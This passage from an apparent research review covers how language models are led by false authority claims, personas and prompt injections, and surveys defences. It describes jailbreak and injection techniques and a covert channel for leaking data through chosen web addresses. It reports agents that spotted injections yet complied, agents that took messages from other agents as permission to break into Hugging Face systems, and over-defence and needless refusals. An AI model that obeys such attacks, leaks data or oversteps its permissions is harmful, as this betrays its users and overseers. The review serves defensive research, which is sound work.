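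The paper describes this as a general boost to instruction following. The effect could also come from damage to the model's output, because steering along a random direction also changed the length of replies and strong steering produced gibberish. The evidence is only a few examples, which aren't enough to show which explanation is right.

### Leaving the assistant's character

Users and developers may legitimately assign a persona, so an attacker who assigns one doesn't need to disguise its source. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how personas affect a chat model's default character. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and collected 1,200 answers per role. A judge model removed the answers that didn't fit the role, and the researchers averaged the activations on the remaining answers to get a vector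 for each role.

They then looked for the directions along which these vectors differed most. The main direction was nearly the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Reviewers and consultants were at one end, and bards and ghosts at the other. The model's ordinary answers lay close to the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as

v = mean(default answers) − mean(role-played answers),

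so that a model's position along v shows how close it is to its usual character. Almost the same directions appeared in a version of Gemma that had not yet had any chat training. The contrast therefore probably comes from the original training text, and chat training places the assistant at one end of it.

To test whether the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues used persona prompts from the 2023 study that first automated them. The prompts still produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without a persona. Steering the models towards the assistant end lowered the harmful share considerably, usually by replacing harmful answers with harmless ones rather than refusals. Steering away from it raised the share slightly. Because the prompts stayed the same throughout, this is causal evidence about the model's internal state, which the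 role probes do not provide. It also fits Damianakis and Psounis's view that safe behaviour depends on the scene.

A model's distance from the assistant end of the axis also predicts whether it will give harmful answers later in a conversation. In tests, Qwen was given a role and asked an unrelated question, then a harmful one. The further its first answer lay from the assistant end, the more often its second was harmful. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so distance accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Near the assistant end, harmful answers were very rare. The choice of character explains some of the remaining variation. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant end, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

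Models also drifted without an assigned persona. In simulated conversations, they kept their usual character while helping with code or writing, but moved away from it when users disclosed emotional distress or pressed them about their nature. The latest user message predicted the model's position well (R² between 0.53 and 0.77), so a persona may fade unless the user keeps reinforcing it. When Qwen was told to play a broker of inside information, it returned to the assistant's range after several practical how-to questions, and then refused a harmful request in half of the reruns.

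The drift under emotional disclosure suggests that some social pressure might work the same way as a persona. Lu and colleagues didn't test claims of authority or pleas meant to make the model break a rule, so this remains a guess.

### Noticing an attack and complying anyway

In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of agents performing AgentDojo tasks. The probes were trained to detect whether the latest tool result contained an injection, regardless of what the agent did next. Across eight open models with up to 2.8 trillion parameters, they reached AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98 on applications, attacks and system prompts absent from their training data. When a search program rewrote injections until they worked, the probes on Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 31B still reached AUROCs of at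 least 0.99. An attack can therefore succeed even when a probe can detect it from the model's activations.

The agents' written reasoning sometimes shows the same gap. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) cites Dong and colleagues' analysis of 634 turns in which the probe on Qwen3 8B had correctly flagged an injection. In 47.0% of them, the model explicitly recognised the risk and still took no defensive action. In another 30.9%, it didn't discuss the risk at all. The 47.0% figure is the most direct evidence that a model can recognise an attack and yield to it, but it doesn't show that the model yielded for a social reason.

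A probe may also detect something other than the injection. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) points out that, in the usual training data, moments after an injection differ from others in their timing and in how much text the agent has just read. Testing on unseen applications reduces this problem but doesn't remove it if those differences appear there too.

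Gupta and Tembey compared five internal signals on the same 2,000 attacks per model and scored successful and failed attacks separately. The table shows how well four of the signals distinguished each group from 1,000 harmless inputs.

| Signal | Qwen3.6 35B: attacks that worked | Qwen3.6 35B: attacks that failed | Gemma 4 26B: attacks that worked | Gemma 4 26B: attacks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
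| Probe trained to spot injections (PIShield) | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Dong and colleagues' exposure probe | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| System score from a role probe | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Attention drawn away from the user's task | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |

PIShield worked best on attacks that failed, perhaps because an obvious attack is easy both to detect and to reject. The role probe worked better on attacks that succeeded, which is consistent with role confusion. But the successful and failed attacks also differ in wording. Of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma, 234 were failed attacks that the researchers had revised by adding a sentence presenting the planted instruction as authoritative. The role probe may be responding to that sentence, whether or not the attack worked.

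Written answers also contain hints of both role-play and confusion about where a claim came from. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) repeats a classic conformity experiment in which a unanimous group gives a wrong answer about the length of lines. GPT-OSS 120B did not follow the group until the prompt named the experiment. It then stated the correct length but still gave the group's answer, possibly as role-play of a famous result. *XYEval* (2026), which tests coding agents that receive bad advice, found cases closer to confusion about the source, in which agents presented the user's wrong suggestion as their own hypothesis. However, a model's written account of its decision may not describe what produced it.

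### Which explanation fits which attack

The explanations don't exclude one another, and each has its best evidence from a different kind of attack.

| Explanation | Attacks it fits best | Best evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model mistakes the source | Forged reasoning, and strangers posing as the user | The same argument mostly fails in another style, and absurd reasons work as well as plausible ones | No experiment changed the role score directly |
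| The model recognises the attack but complies | Injections that the agent mentions in its own reasoning | Agents wrote down the risk and took no defensive action | Nothing ties the compliance to a social reason |
| The model leaves the assistant role | Assigned personas | Steering changes the share of harmful answers to the same prompts | No test of authority claims |

The controlled experiments on authority help separate deference from role confusion and persona drift. Meincke and colleagues changed the name in a prompt from Jim Smith to Andrew Ng, and compliance jumped. Both versions were recognizably from the user, and neither gave the model a new character, so role confusion and persona drift don't readily explain the jump. That leaves some form of deference to the name, but nobody has measured that deference inside the model.

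All three explanations could apply to the stranger's email that claims to come from the administrator. Researchers could distinguish them by taking these measurements on the email with and without the claim. If the model misidentifies the source, the claim should raise the command's user or system score. If the model detects the attack but complies because of the claimed authority, leaks should increase while that score stays flat and the exposure signal stays high. If the model leaves the assistant role, its position on the Assistant Axis should shift. None of these studies made that comparison.

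Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models. Ye and colleagues probed four of them, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and attacked closed models without probing them. Forged reasoning worked on more than 80% of requests with o4-mini and on 17% to 52% with the GPT-5 models, as role confusion would predict. But success rates can't confirm that role confusion is the cause, and only OpenAI could probe these models. One developer, Anthropic, has published a limited result of this kind. Gupta and Tembey describe how its researchers read the internal state of Claude Opus 4.5 and found that the model had marked some search results as a prompt injection, although its answer didn't mention one.

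## Defences that change the model

Developers can train a model to resist false claims of authority, or alter its activations while it runs. Either way, they first have to decide how the model should respond when a user claims to be an administrator, a nurse or a security tester. OpenAI publishes its decisions in the *Model Spec*, but only testing can show how closely a model follows them.

### Rules for claims the model can't check

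The examples in the October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, since revised, treat unverified claims in several ways. In one, a user who says they run a small shop asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. OpenAI wants the model to answer in general terms, although a thief could tell the same story. The company regards such a lie as misuse by the user, which it handles through its usage policies.

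In another example, a user gives his age, mentions his two daughters and asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. The model should offer general arguments without tailoring them to him. OpenAI points out that otherwise anyone could get around the ban on targeted political manipulation by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. The ban on detailed instructions for making drugs or weapons applies whatever the context, so a professional credential makes no difference.

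In all of these cases, the model doesn't have to work out whether the user is telling the truth, because OpenAI would accept each intended answer even if the user were lying.

OpenAI also wants the model to avoid debating how higher-ranked rules apply to its current behaviour. Unless explicitly instructed otherwise, OpenAI's model should act as if its actions have real effects, even when it seems to be in a simulation or a test. In two of the disclosed incidents that Damianakis and Psounis classified, attackers used the pretext that nothing was real.

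When the source of an instruction is unclear, the model should ask a person who may know. For example, a user might paste in an article about productivity and ask for a summary for colleagues, but the last line is an instruction to search the user's mail for social security numbers. The model should write the summary, point out the odd line and ask whether the user meant it. Another user might tell the model to follow the security updates on a company wiki page that includes an order to switch off two-factor authentication. The user has delegated authority to that page, but the model should still check before it acts.

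### Training on conflicting instructions

Wallace and colleagues introduced the instruction hierarchy in 2024. According to *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, they trained models on synthetic conflicts that they did not release. Those models are now outdated, but training on synthetic conflicts is still the main way to teach the hierarchy.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe OpenAI's current version of this training and write the ranking as a procedure. The model starts with every possible response and goes through the roles from highest to lowest. If Bᵢ₋₁ is the set of responses still acceptable after the higher roles, and Cᵢ is the set that role i's instructions allow, then

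Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they don't.

Suppose a developer forbids the model to reveal a PIN. If the user asks for a reply in French, the model can obey both by answering in French without revealing the PIN. If the user asks for the PIN, the two instructions conflict, and the model should ignore the user's request. This holds even if the user adds "I am the system administrator", because a message's rank depends on its role, not on what its writer claims.

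The procedure helps less if the developer has written that only administrators may see the PIN, because the two instructions then don't necessarily conflict. The model has to decide whether the user is an administrator, and the user's claim may be its only evidence.

Guo and colleagues designed the training to avoid three problems. A model can fail a test because the task is too hard, so the failure is weak evidence of how it ranks instructions. It can learn to earn rewards by refusing everything. If another model awards the rewards, the trained model can learn to fool it. They therefore chose easy tasks that a short program can grade, and included some in which a refusal counts as a failure.

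A language model first writes each task, consisting of a high-priority instruction, an empty slot for a lower-priority message and a program that grades responses. The instruction might be to include the word "kiwi", to answer in a fixed data format or never to reveal a PIN. During training, an attacker model without safety training fills the slot. It drafts a message, tests it on the current version of the model being trained, checks whether the response passed the grader, and can revise the message and try again until it runs out of attempts. The model being trained then answers the final message several times, and reinforcement learning makes the answers that passed more likely. The attacker isn't trained, but its messages get harder to resist because it tests them on a model that is improving.

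Guo and colleagues left jailbreaks out of the training because a simple program can't check whether an answer is harmful, so any improvement in safety had to carry over from training tasks about kiwis and PINs. The table compares GPT-5 mini before and after training.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Conflicts between developer and user | 83% | 95% |
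| Conflicts between system and developer | 86% | 86% |
| OpenAI's internal prompt-injection test | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public security test | 88% | 91% |
| Unsafe responses, with safety rules in the system prompt | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 83% | 83% |
| Chat responses preferred to those of OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |
| Score for a style that users like | 0.46 | 0.40 |

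The training carried over to safety rules in the system prompt, which the model followed more often while remaining about as helpful. Ordinary chat got slightly worse, which matters because most conversations contain no conflict. The perfect score on the internal test is less impressive than it looks, because the test is a fixed set of attacks and the two models' scores on CyberSecEval 2 differ by only three points.

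In one set of attacks held out of training, called Impersonation, a fake system message gives the attacker authority. The trained model resisted these attacks better, but they spoof the structure of the conversation, so the result may not extend to a user who claims in plain prose to be the administrator. None of the other tests isolates a claim of authority, a deadline or flattery.

### Treating lower-ranked text as data

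During an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the agents mistook messages from other agents for permission to override the security rules in their system messages. An unverified claim of permission can therefore mislead an agent even without a human attacker.

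Chen and colleagues argue that models need training on more kinds of conflict. They divide a task into a goal, such as summarising a paper, and constraints, such as using exactly three bullet points. OpenAI's *IH-Challenge* and HieraSuite, a similar training set from NVIDIA, contained conflicts between two constraints or between a constraint and a goal, but none between two goals.

To fill this gap, they wrote pairs of instructions that operate on each other. For example, the system message tells the model to put the user's message inside a pair of tags, while the user's message tells it to swap the capital and small letters in the system message. If s and u are the two messages, and T_s and T_u the operations they ask for, then

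desired response = T_s(u), and undesired response = T_u(s).

A correct response puts the user's sentence inside the tags without obeying it. A program can compute both responses in a pair exactly, so the researchers needed no judge. They made 9,544 pairs and trained two small open models, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 12B, to prefer the correct response.

The main measure, the conflict resistance rate, is a model's performance on a task with a conflict divided by its performance on the same task without one. A model that scores 80% without a conflict and 60% with one has a rate of 75%. On four benchmarks of more realistic tasks, the average rate rose by 34.3 points for Qwen and 19.4 for Gemma. Adding the new pairs to a subset of HieraSuite produced rates 18.0 and 10.5 points higher, respectively, than using that subset alone. In one example, the original Qwen tried to run an installer because a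 file in a code repository contained an instruction to do so. The trained version summarised the repository and asked for permission first.

A ratio like this can also rise because the model has become worse at tasks without conflicts. That doesn't seem to explain the gains here, since average performance on those tasks changed by only +1.7 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Gemma. In a small fraction of cases the ratio exceeded 100%, meaning the model did better with a conflict than without one. Chen and colleagues call this over-defence and suggest adding examples without conflicts to the training data.

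One defence trains a model to treat the higher-ranked instruction as a function and the lower-ranked message as its input. This suits an assistant that should only summarise a stranger's email. It suits a shop's support bot less well, because a customer's message is supposed to contain requests that the bot carries out within the developer's rules. If those rules allow administrators to approve late refunds, a customer might falsely claim to be an administrator. The claim would come from a permitted user through the right channel, so even a perfect separation of instructions from data would leave the bot to decide whether to believe it.

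The separation is also imperfect for emails. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, still followed those in many of the replayed LLMail-Inject emails.

### Training a model to hold its position

Hierarchy training teaches a model whom to obey, while training against sycophancy teaches it to keep to the evidence when someone pressures it. Mohsin and colleagues designed their anti-sycophancy training around claims of expertise, reusing the opposing passages of evidence, C and C′, and the claims of authority from their experiments.

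The model first answers from the evidence with no pressure, which gives a baseline b(C). It then answers again under pressure. A classifier scores how strongly the new answer y contradicts the baseline, and the reward for resisting pressure is

R_p = 1 − contradiction(b(C), y).

The baseline changes whenever the evidence does, so a model can't earn this reward by stubbornly repeating one answer. It could still earn some of it with a vague reply that contradicts nothing. Mohsin and colleagues therefore add further terms:

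R = αR_q + βR_c + γR_p + εR_pos − δR_g.

R_c rewards answers that support the baseline's position. When the evidence contradicts the claimed expert, R_pos rewards the model for siding with the evidence. R_g penalises hedging and agreement with the expert's opinion, and R_q rewards correct answers in mathematics and physics. Opinion questions have no R_q, and its weight goes to R_p.

During reinforcement learning, the model writes four answers to each prompt and learns from how each scores against their average. This step seems essential. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B only to imitate good answers written without pressure, its answers to factual questions changed more between weak and strong pressure, with the difference rising from 0.030 to 0.143 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning then brought the difference back to 0.031.

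Other models improved more, with the same measure falling from 0.112 to 0.071 for Llama 3 and from 0.049 to 0.032 for Mistral 7B. The average share of answers in which a model kept its position under pressure rose from 96.1% to 97.2% on factual questions and from 94.2% to 96.6% on opinion questions. These gains are small because the models rarely changed their position even before training. The published scores for Llama 3.1 probably contain an error, since all four results after training are identical for factual and opinion questions.

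The effect was larger on a separate test, SycophancyEval. In one part of it, the prompt suggests a wrong answer. Training reduced how often five models went along with the suggestion by about 16 percentage points each, although they had not been trained on prompts of that kind. After training, they still went along with it 53% to 64% of the time.

Resistance to authority didn't extend to every kind of pressure. The trained model did no better than the original on opinion questions where the user was emotionally invested in a view. It also didn't improve when the question contained a false assumption, because resisting that requires the model to challenge the premise. A developer who wants protection against emotional appeals would probably have to train for them directly.

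Mohsin and colleagues measured only what the models said. Testing the trained models as email agents would show whether they also resist attacks.

### Steering the hierarchy while the model runs

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (July 2026) introduces V-Steer, which changes how strongly each instruction affects the output without any retraining. A language model combines information from earlier tokens through components called attention heads. The output of one head is

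o = Σ αₜvₜ,

where vₜ is the information the head takes from token t and αₜ is the weight it gives that token. V-Steer multiplies vₜ by 3.5 for the tokens of the system's instruction and by 0.25 for those of the conflicting one. This has the same effect on the sum as changing the weights. V-Steer edits only the heads through which the lower-ranked instruction contributes more than the higher-ranked one to the first token of the reply. It makes the edit once, before the model starts writing, so generation slows by only about 1%.

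On the contradictory writing instructions from *Control Illusion*, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models followed the system message 4% to 18% of the time without V-Steer and 70% to 92% of the time with it. Telling the models that they must always follow the system's constraint never got them above 32%. On IHEval, a broader benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B scored 47.6 with V-Steer and a written reminder of the hierarchy, close to the 46.5 it scored with a method that retrains the model. All these models date from 2024.

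The paper also uses V-Steer to try to counteract social framing in the *Control Illusion* prompts, where, for example, a CEO's constraint conflicts with an intern's. V-Steer weakened the constraint from the high-status source and strengthened the other. The share of responses that followed the high-status source fell from 31–61% to 8–23%, which the paper reports as an improvement.

A model that ignored status would follow the CEO in about half of the conflicts it resolved, so scores this low suggest that steering went beyond removing the bias and made the models favour the intern. Some of the drop could also come from responses that followed neither constraint. The researchers also told V-Steer which words belonged to which source. In a real attack, nobody has marked the false claim in advance, and weakening every claim to be an administrator would weaken the true ones equally.

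A simpler version of V-Steer avoids marking individual instructions by strengthening the whole system message and weakening the whole user message. The user message also contains the task, so weakening it reduces task performance. Llama 3.1 8B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 66.1% to 57.6%. With milder suppression it scored 64.2%, while compliance with the system message still rose from 6.8% to 60.6%. When the system and the user agreed, standard V-Steer lowered the average IHEval score by only 2 points, but scores in two security categories fell by about 8 points each.

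In their work on the Assistant Axis, Lu and colleagues made persona prompts less effective by steering the model towards the assistant's usual character. This defence doesn't require anyone to find the conflicting instructions, but it might also weaken personas that a developer has legitimately assigned.

### Attackers who adapt

Most of these results come from fixed sets of prompts, but a real attacker can keep changing a prompt until it works. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, is the best-known demonstration of this difference. According to a summary by Ye and colleagues, human attackers routinely reached 100% success rates against models with nearly perfect scores on safety benchmarks.

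Ye and colleagues take both this and their own results as a sign that models memorise familiar attacks. A benchmark that repeats known wordings can't distinguish a model that has memorised them from one that identifies where a command came from.

Unusually, Guo and colleagues tested their own defence against people who adapted their attacks. They hired 127 remote workers in the United States to attack three systems on the 19 types of task used in training. In the third system, a second copy of the trained model checked each response, and the attack failed if the copy found a violation. The bounty for each system and task type grew by $30 for every worker assigned to it, usually reaching $510, and was split among the workers who succeeded. Hard tasks therefore paid well, and workers had a reason not to share their methods.

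| System | Assignments | Average attempts per assignment | Assignments that succeeded | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 271 | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| After hierarchy training | 265 | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| After training, with the monitor | 268 | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

Training cut the attackers' success rate by about two-thirds, even though they tried harder. This is better evidence for the defence than any of its benchmark scores. The monitor's additional benefit is less certain, because the difference between about 19 successes and 31 would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

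The 11.7% figure appears to be the success rate for individual workers, since there were only 19 types of task. If 17 people independently attacked the same type of task, each with an 11.7% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.883¹⁷, or about 88%. The true figure is probably lower, because some types of task will have been much harder than others, but a defence that stops most individual attackers may still fail against a group.

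Guo and colleagues also trained an attacker model by reinforcement learning, a method they credit partly to *The Attacker Moves Second*. The attacker began with a low success rate against the defended model and gradually improved. The monitor slowed its progress considerably, though it had seemed to add little on fixed tests. Adaptive testing can therefore make a defence look more valuable as well as less. Other additions, such as repeating the developer's instruction after the user's message, helped the original GPT-5 mini. On the trained model, they improved robustness only slightly and reduced capability by more, and some made both worse.

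The workers could use any wording they liked, and the results don't separate social pressure from other methods. The results show that the trained model is harder to prompt into breaking a rule, but not whether training weakened the effect of claims of authority more or less than that of plain commands.

The other defences have weaker support. Chen and colleagues say they didn't test attacks adapted to their trained models and don't know whether the gains would hold against such attacks. V-Steer's results come from fixed benchmarks. An attacker who knew about V-Steer might try to write a request that doesn't look like a conflicting instruction, so that V-Steer would have nothing to suppress.

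### When the claim is true

A nurse, administrator or security tester who gives a true reason for a request may use the same words as an attacker, so training that rewards a model only for resisting will teach it to refuse their requests too.

Guo and colleagues measured part of this drawback by repeating their training without the tasks that penalise a model for refusing harmless requests made to look forbidden. In one of these tasks, the developer gives the model a password and states that it isn't confidential, and the model fails if it refuses to repeat the password.

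| Score (higher is better) | All training tasks | Without the tasks that penalise refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness to conflicting instructions | 0.941 | 0.957 |
| Avoiding needless refusals | 0.950 | 0.831 |
| Safety | 0.957 | 0.974 |
| Helpfulness on sensitive requests | 0.773 | 0.613 |

A developer who looked only at the robustness and safety scores would choose the version without those tasks and get a much less helpful model. Every claim that training made a model more robust therefore needs a matching test on harmless requests. With all the tasks included, the trained model scored 0.90 on a separate test of needless refusals, compared with 0.91 before training.

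In these tests, however, the permission comes from a higher-ranked message, which the model should believe. The nurse's permission comes from her own account of herself. Since text alone can't prove identity, the model will accept a given message from an honest person and a liar with the same probability a. Suppose a share p of the people who send that message are honest, refusing an honest person costs H, and helping a liar does damage D. The expected loss is

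L = p(1 − a)H + (1 − p)aD.

Let p be the share of people sending the message who are honest, H the damage done by a wrongful refusal, and D the damage done by accepting a false claim. The loss is smallest if the model always accepts when pH is greater than (1 − p)D and always refuses when it is smaller. If 95% of senders are honest, accepting is better as long as a false claim does less than 19 times the damage of a wrongful refusal. A shopkeeper's question about shoplifting easily meets that condition and a request for weapon instructions does not, which fits the way OpenAI treats the two.

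The share p will change over time, because more attackers will use a claim once they learn that it works, and a policy that was right at first can become wrong. Estimating p and H would require records of real requests whose truthfulness someone later checked, and records of what happened to the honest people the model refused.

A model can also reduce the loss by changing what it offers. The general answer about shoplifting gives a shopkeeper most of what they need but is little use to a thief, so it lowers D without adding much to H. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks how to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. The model should refuse to help with the forgery but suggest other ways to deal with the delay. A patient with a genuine claim still gets some help, and someone lying about their claim learns nothing that would help them forge a signature.

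## Defences outside the model

A model can't distinguish an impostor from an administrator if both send the same text in the same context, so the application needs information from outside the message to tell them apart.

Without that information, a model may have to turn away many honest people, even when most claims are true. Suppose 99% of the people who claim to be an administrator are telling the truth. Complying with an honest claim gains 1 unit, complying with a false one loses 200, and refusing gains and loses nothing. Accepting the claim then has an expected gain of 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 units and an expected loss of 0.01 × 200 = 2.0 units. The model does better to refuse everybody, although 99% of the people it turns away are honest.

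A check elsewhere can recover most of what refusal wastes. If the check admits every real administrator and also a share e of the impostors, the expected result per request is

0.99 − 2e.

Even a check that misses one impostor in ten leaves 0.79 units. The application can also limit the harm from a false claim. If it caps that harm at 50 units, accepting everyone without an identity check yields 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49 units. But if impostors grow from 1% to 2% of claimants, the result falls to 0.98 − 1.00 = −0.02.

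### Checking identity in the application

A login is the simplest source of outside information. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) discusses a furniture shop's chatbot that a customer might persuade to return somebody else's order. The application can ask for the customer's credentials when the model tries to start the return, or it can restrict the whole session to that customer's data. If the session is restricted, the model cannot open another person's order even if it treats the customer as an administrator.

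The same method works for the support bot that lets administrators approve late refunds. The refund tool looks up the account behind the session and pays only if that account has permission, regardless of what the customer writes in the chat.

A login shows who is acting, but not which actions the task covers. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that notices a subscription is about to lapse. The vendor and amount may be within the agent's limits, but renewing means signing a new contract, which nobody asked it to do. OpenAI therefore recommends short-lived credentials that cover a single task and a separate authorisation check at the system the agent is trying to use. It also recommends keeping credentials out of the model's context.

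The model can't serve as the identity check. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) told five models that the user was one of their developers. All five rejected the bare claim. Abbas and Xu then asked each model to write questions only a developer could answer, and replied with detailed answers prepared from public information. Claude refused to set the test. ChatGPT set one but said the answers could show knowledge, not identity. Qwen3.7-Plus, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 3.2 graded the answers and accepted the user as a developer, although the user had supplied only more text.

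When Abbas and Xu asked Qwen and Mistral what the new status changed, both said it gave the user no extra access. This is only partly reassuring, because the experiment gave the models no tools to misuse and the published results show one outcome per model. If an application stored "verified developer" in its memory or passed it to a tool, the mistake would give the user real permissions.

Genuine identities can also mislead a model. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) studies how displayed identities influence systems of cooperating agents. It reports that, in tests with the model MiniMax-M3, proving the identities genuine raised one measure of harm in every agent framework tested, because the proof made the identities more credible. Hiding the identities helped most consistently, improving 20 of 24 combinations of framework and measure. The result favours sending proof of identity to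 the software that controls the tools, which can check it against a list of permissions. Shapira and colleagues suggested writing the owner's permanent Discord ID into the agent's instructions, but the model would still have to make the comparison.

### Signed instructions

An agent's context also contains text from programs, documents and other agents, which a user's login doesn't cover. Signing schemes are meant to label each piece of text in a way that outsiders can't forge. Two proposals from 2024, now mainly of historical interest, relied on the model to recognise the labels. In *Signed-Prompt*, an encoder rewrites authorised commands into a signed form, and an adjusted model acts only on commands in that form. *FATH* puts tool results between random tags and tells the model that nothing between them has authority.

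Peh's *Prompt Fencing* (2025) moved part of the check into ordinary software. The application labels each segment of the prompt with its type, source and trust rating, then uses a private key to sign the segment and label together. A gateway verifies the signatures and rejects any prompt with a forged label before it reaches the model. Of 300 attacks on models from two providers, 260 (86.7%) succeeded without fencing and none with it. *A2AS* (2025) proposes a similar scheme, in which software uses a hash of a prompt's origin and content to reject altered prompts.

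No successes in 300 independent trials would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 1%, and Peh did not let attackers adapt. A valid cryptographic signature proves that a label is genuine, but the defence also depends on the model obeying the label. Current models have no training on such labels, so Peh explained them in the prompt.

Peh mostly tested structural spoofing, using false boundaries, notes disguised as system messages, and forged fences. He says he did not test indirect injection or persuasion. A signature wouldn't show whether a social claim is true. If a customer writes "I am the system administrator", the application will correctly sign the sentence as untrusted text from a customer, but the bot will still have to decide whether to believe it.

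### Detectors and marked data

A detector reads incoming text and flags likely attacks before the agent acts on them. Some detectors are small classifiers, and others are general language models instructed to look for injections. Spotlighting, a Microsoft method, instead marks outside text as data. *Defense Against Prompt Injection Attack by Leveraging Attack Techniques* (2024) groups it with other proposals that use special tokens to delimit data. Persistent participants in the LLMail-Inject contest got past both kinds of defence.

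Detectors do much better on fixed tests. Peh cites false positive and false negative rates below 1% on AgentDojo for PromptArmor, which uses an off-the-shelf language model as a filter. Most AgentDojo templates contain social engineering, so this is some evidence that a detector can catch socially framed attacks. But most of those templates also contain forged tags, which are easier to spot. Neither these figures nor the contest's results include a separate detection rate for authority claims or deadlines in plain prose.

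A detector with a low error rate can still produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose one email in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary emails. Among 10,000 emails, it will flag about one attack and 100 harmless messages. A company that blocks every flagged email will lose real correspondence, and one that has its staff review them will spend most of their time on harmless messages.

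In its March 2026 article on agent design, OpenAI raises a deeper objection to relying on filters, arguing that spotting a well-made attack is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. The email in the restructuring attack on ChatGPT referred to materials that the reader had supposedly flagged at a meeting the previous Thursday. A filter with access only to the email can't check whether the meeting took place. Access to the calendar would help with this lie, but even a real meeting wouldn't authorise the transfer of an employee's address.

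The objection applies less to blunt commands, which a detector can often recognise from their wording. Detectors are therefore still useful as a first layer that takes little compute.

### Limits on a deceived agent

OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service employee who can issue refunds and gift cards. Customers sometimes lie, for example by claiming that a refund never arrived, or threaten harm if they don't get one. The employer gives the employee rules but doesn't expect them to detect every lie. Software limits how much the employee can refund and flags suspicious messages. This limit is the cap from the opening calculation, and it keeps the losses from some successful lies small enough for the company to afford.

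To find where an agent needs such limits, OpenAI uses source-sink analysis. A source is any way for an attacker to influence the agent, such as an email or a web page. A sink is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending a message or following a link. An attack needs both. In the meeting-notes example, the stranger's email is the source and the tool for sending mail is the sink. The developer can put the control on the sink and leave the source open, so that the assistant can still summarise email from strangers.

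Links are a less obvious sink. A web address can carry data after the site's name, so a deceived agent can leak a secret just by loading a page or image from the attacker's site. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a list of trusted sites isn't enough, because many respectable sites forward visitors to other addresses and a strict list produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them.

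OpenAI's control, called Safe Url, checks the exact address instead. A separate crawler, which has no access to anybody's conversations, records public addresses in an index. If the address the agent is trying to load is already in the index, it probably doesn't contain the user's private data, and the agent can load it. Otherwise ChatGPT tries another route or shows the user a warning. OpenAI says that ChatGPT asks for confirmation of every link to sites that have asked not to be indexed.

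Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a security researcher's assessment, calls the control a significant improvement but notes that an agent could still leak information through its choice of which public addresses to visit. With 36 addresses, each visit can stand for a letter or digit and carry log₂ 36, or about 5.2, bits. This is slow for a long document but might be enough for a short code. Safe Url covers links, searches and navigation but not email, so the email tool needs its own control to stop an assistant from sending out the meeting notes.

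### The Rule of Two and the design patterns

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers developers a simple test for the whole agent. Within one session, an agent that works without supervision should have at most two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside.

The assistant in the meeting-notes example has all three. A developer could let it read mail only from trusted senders, which would block the stranger's order but also enquiries from new customers. Removing its access to private data would prevent it from leaking that data, but it could no longer summarise the inbox. The most practical choice is probably to let it send mail only to trusted recipients and require human approval for anyone else. The user would still get summaries and could write to colleagues without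 interruption. Meta illustrates the rule with hypothetical agents and does not measure how much each restriction reduces their usefulness.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six more specific designs, all based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger consequential actions. The table applies them to the user's request for an inbox summary and the stranger's order to send the notes.

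| Design pattern | Effect on the stranger's order | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never sees the emails | The summary, unless ordinary software can write it |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its steps before reading, and sending isn't one of them | Changes of plan in response to an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each email and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Free-form summaries |
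| Dual model | A model without tools reads the emails, and a model with tools handles the results unseen | Actions chosen on the basis of an email's contents |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before reading, and the program contains no sending step | Tasks that the model can't program in advance |
| Context minimisation | None, because it removes the user's words from the context, not the stranger's | Replies that depend on the removed words |

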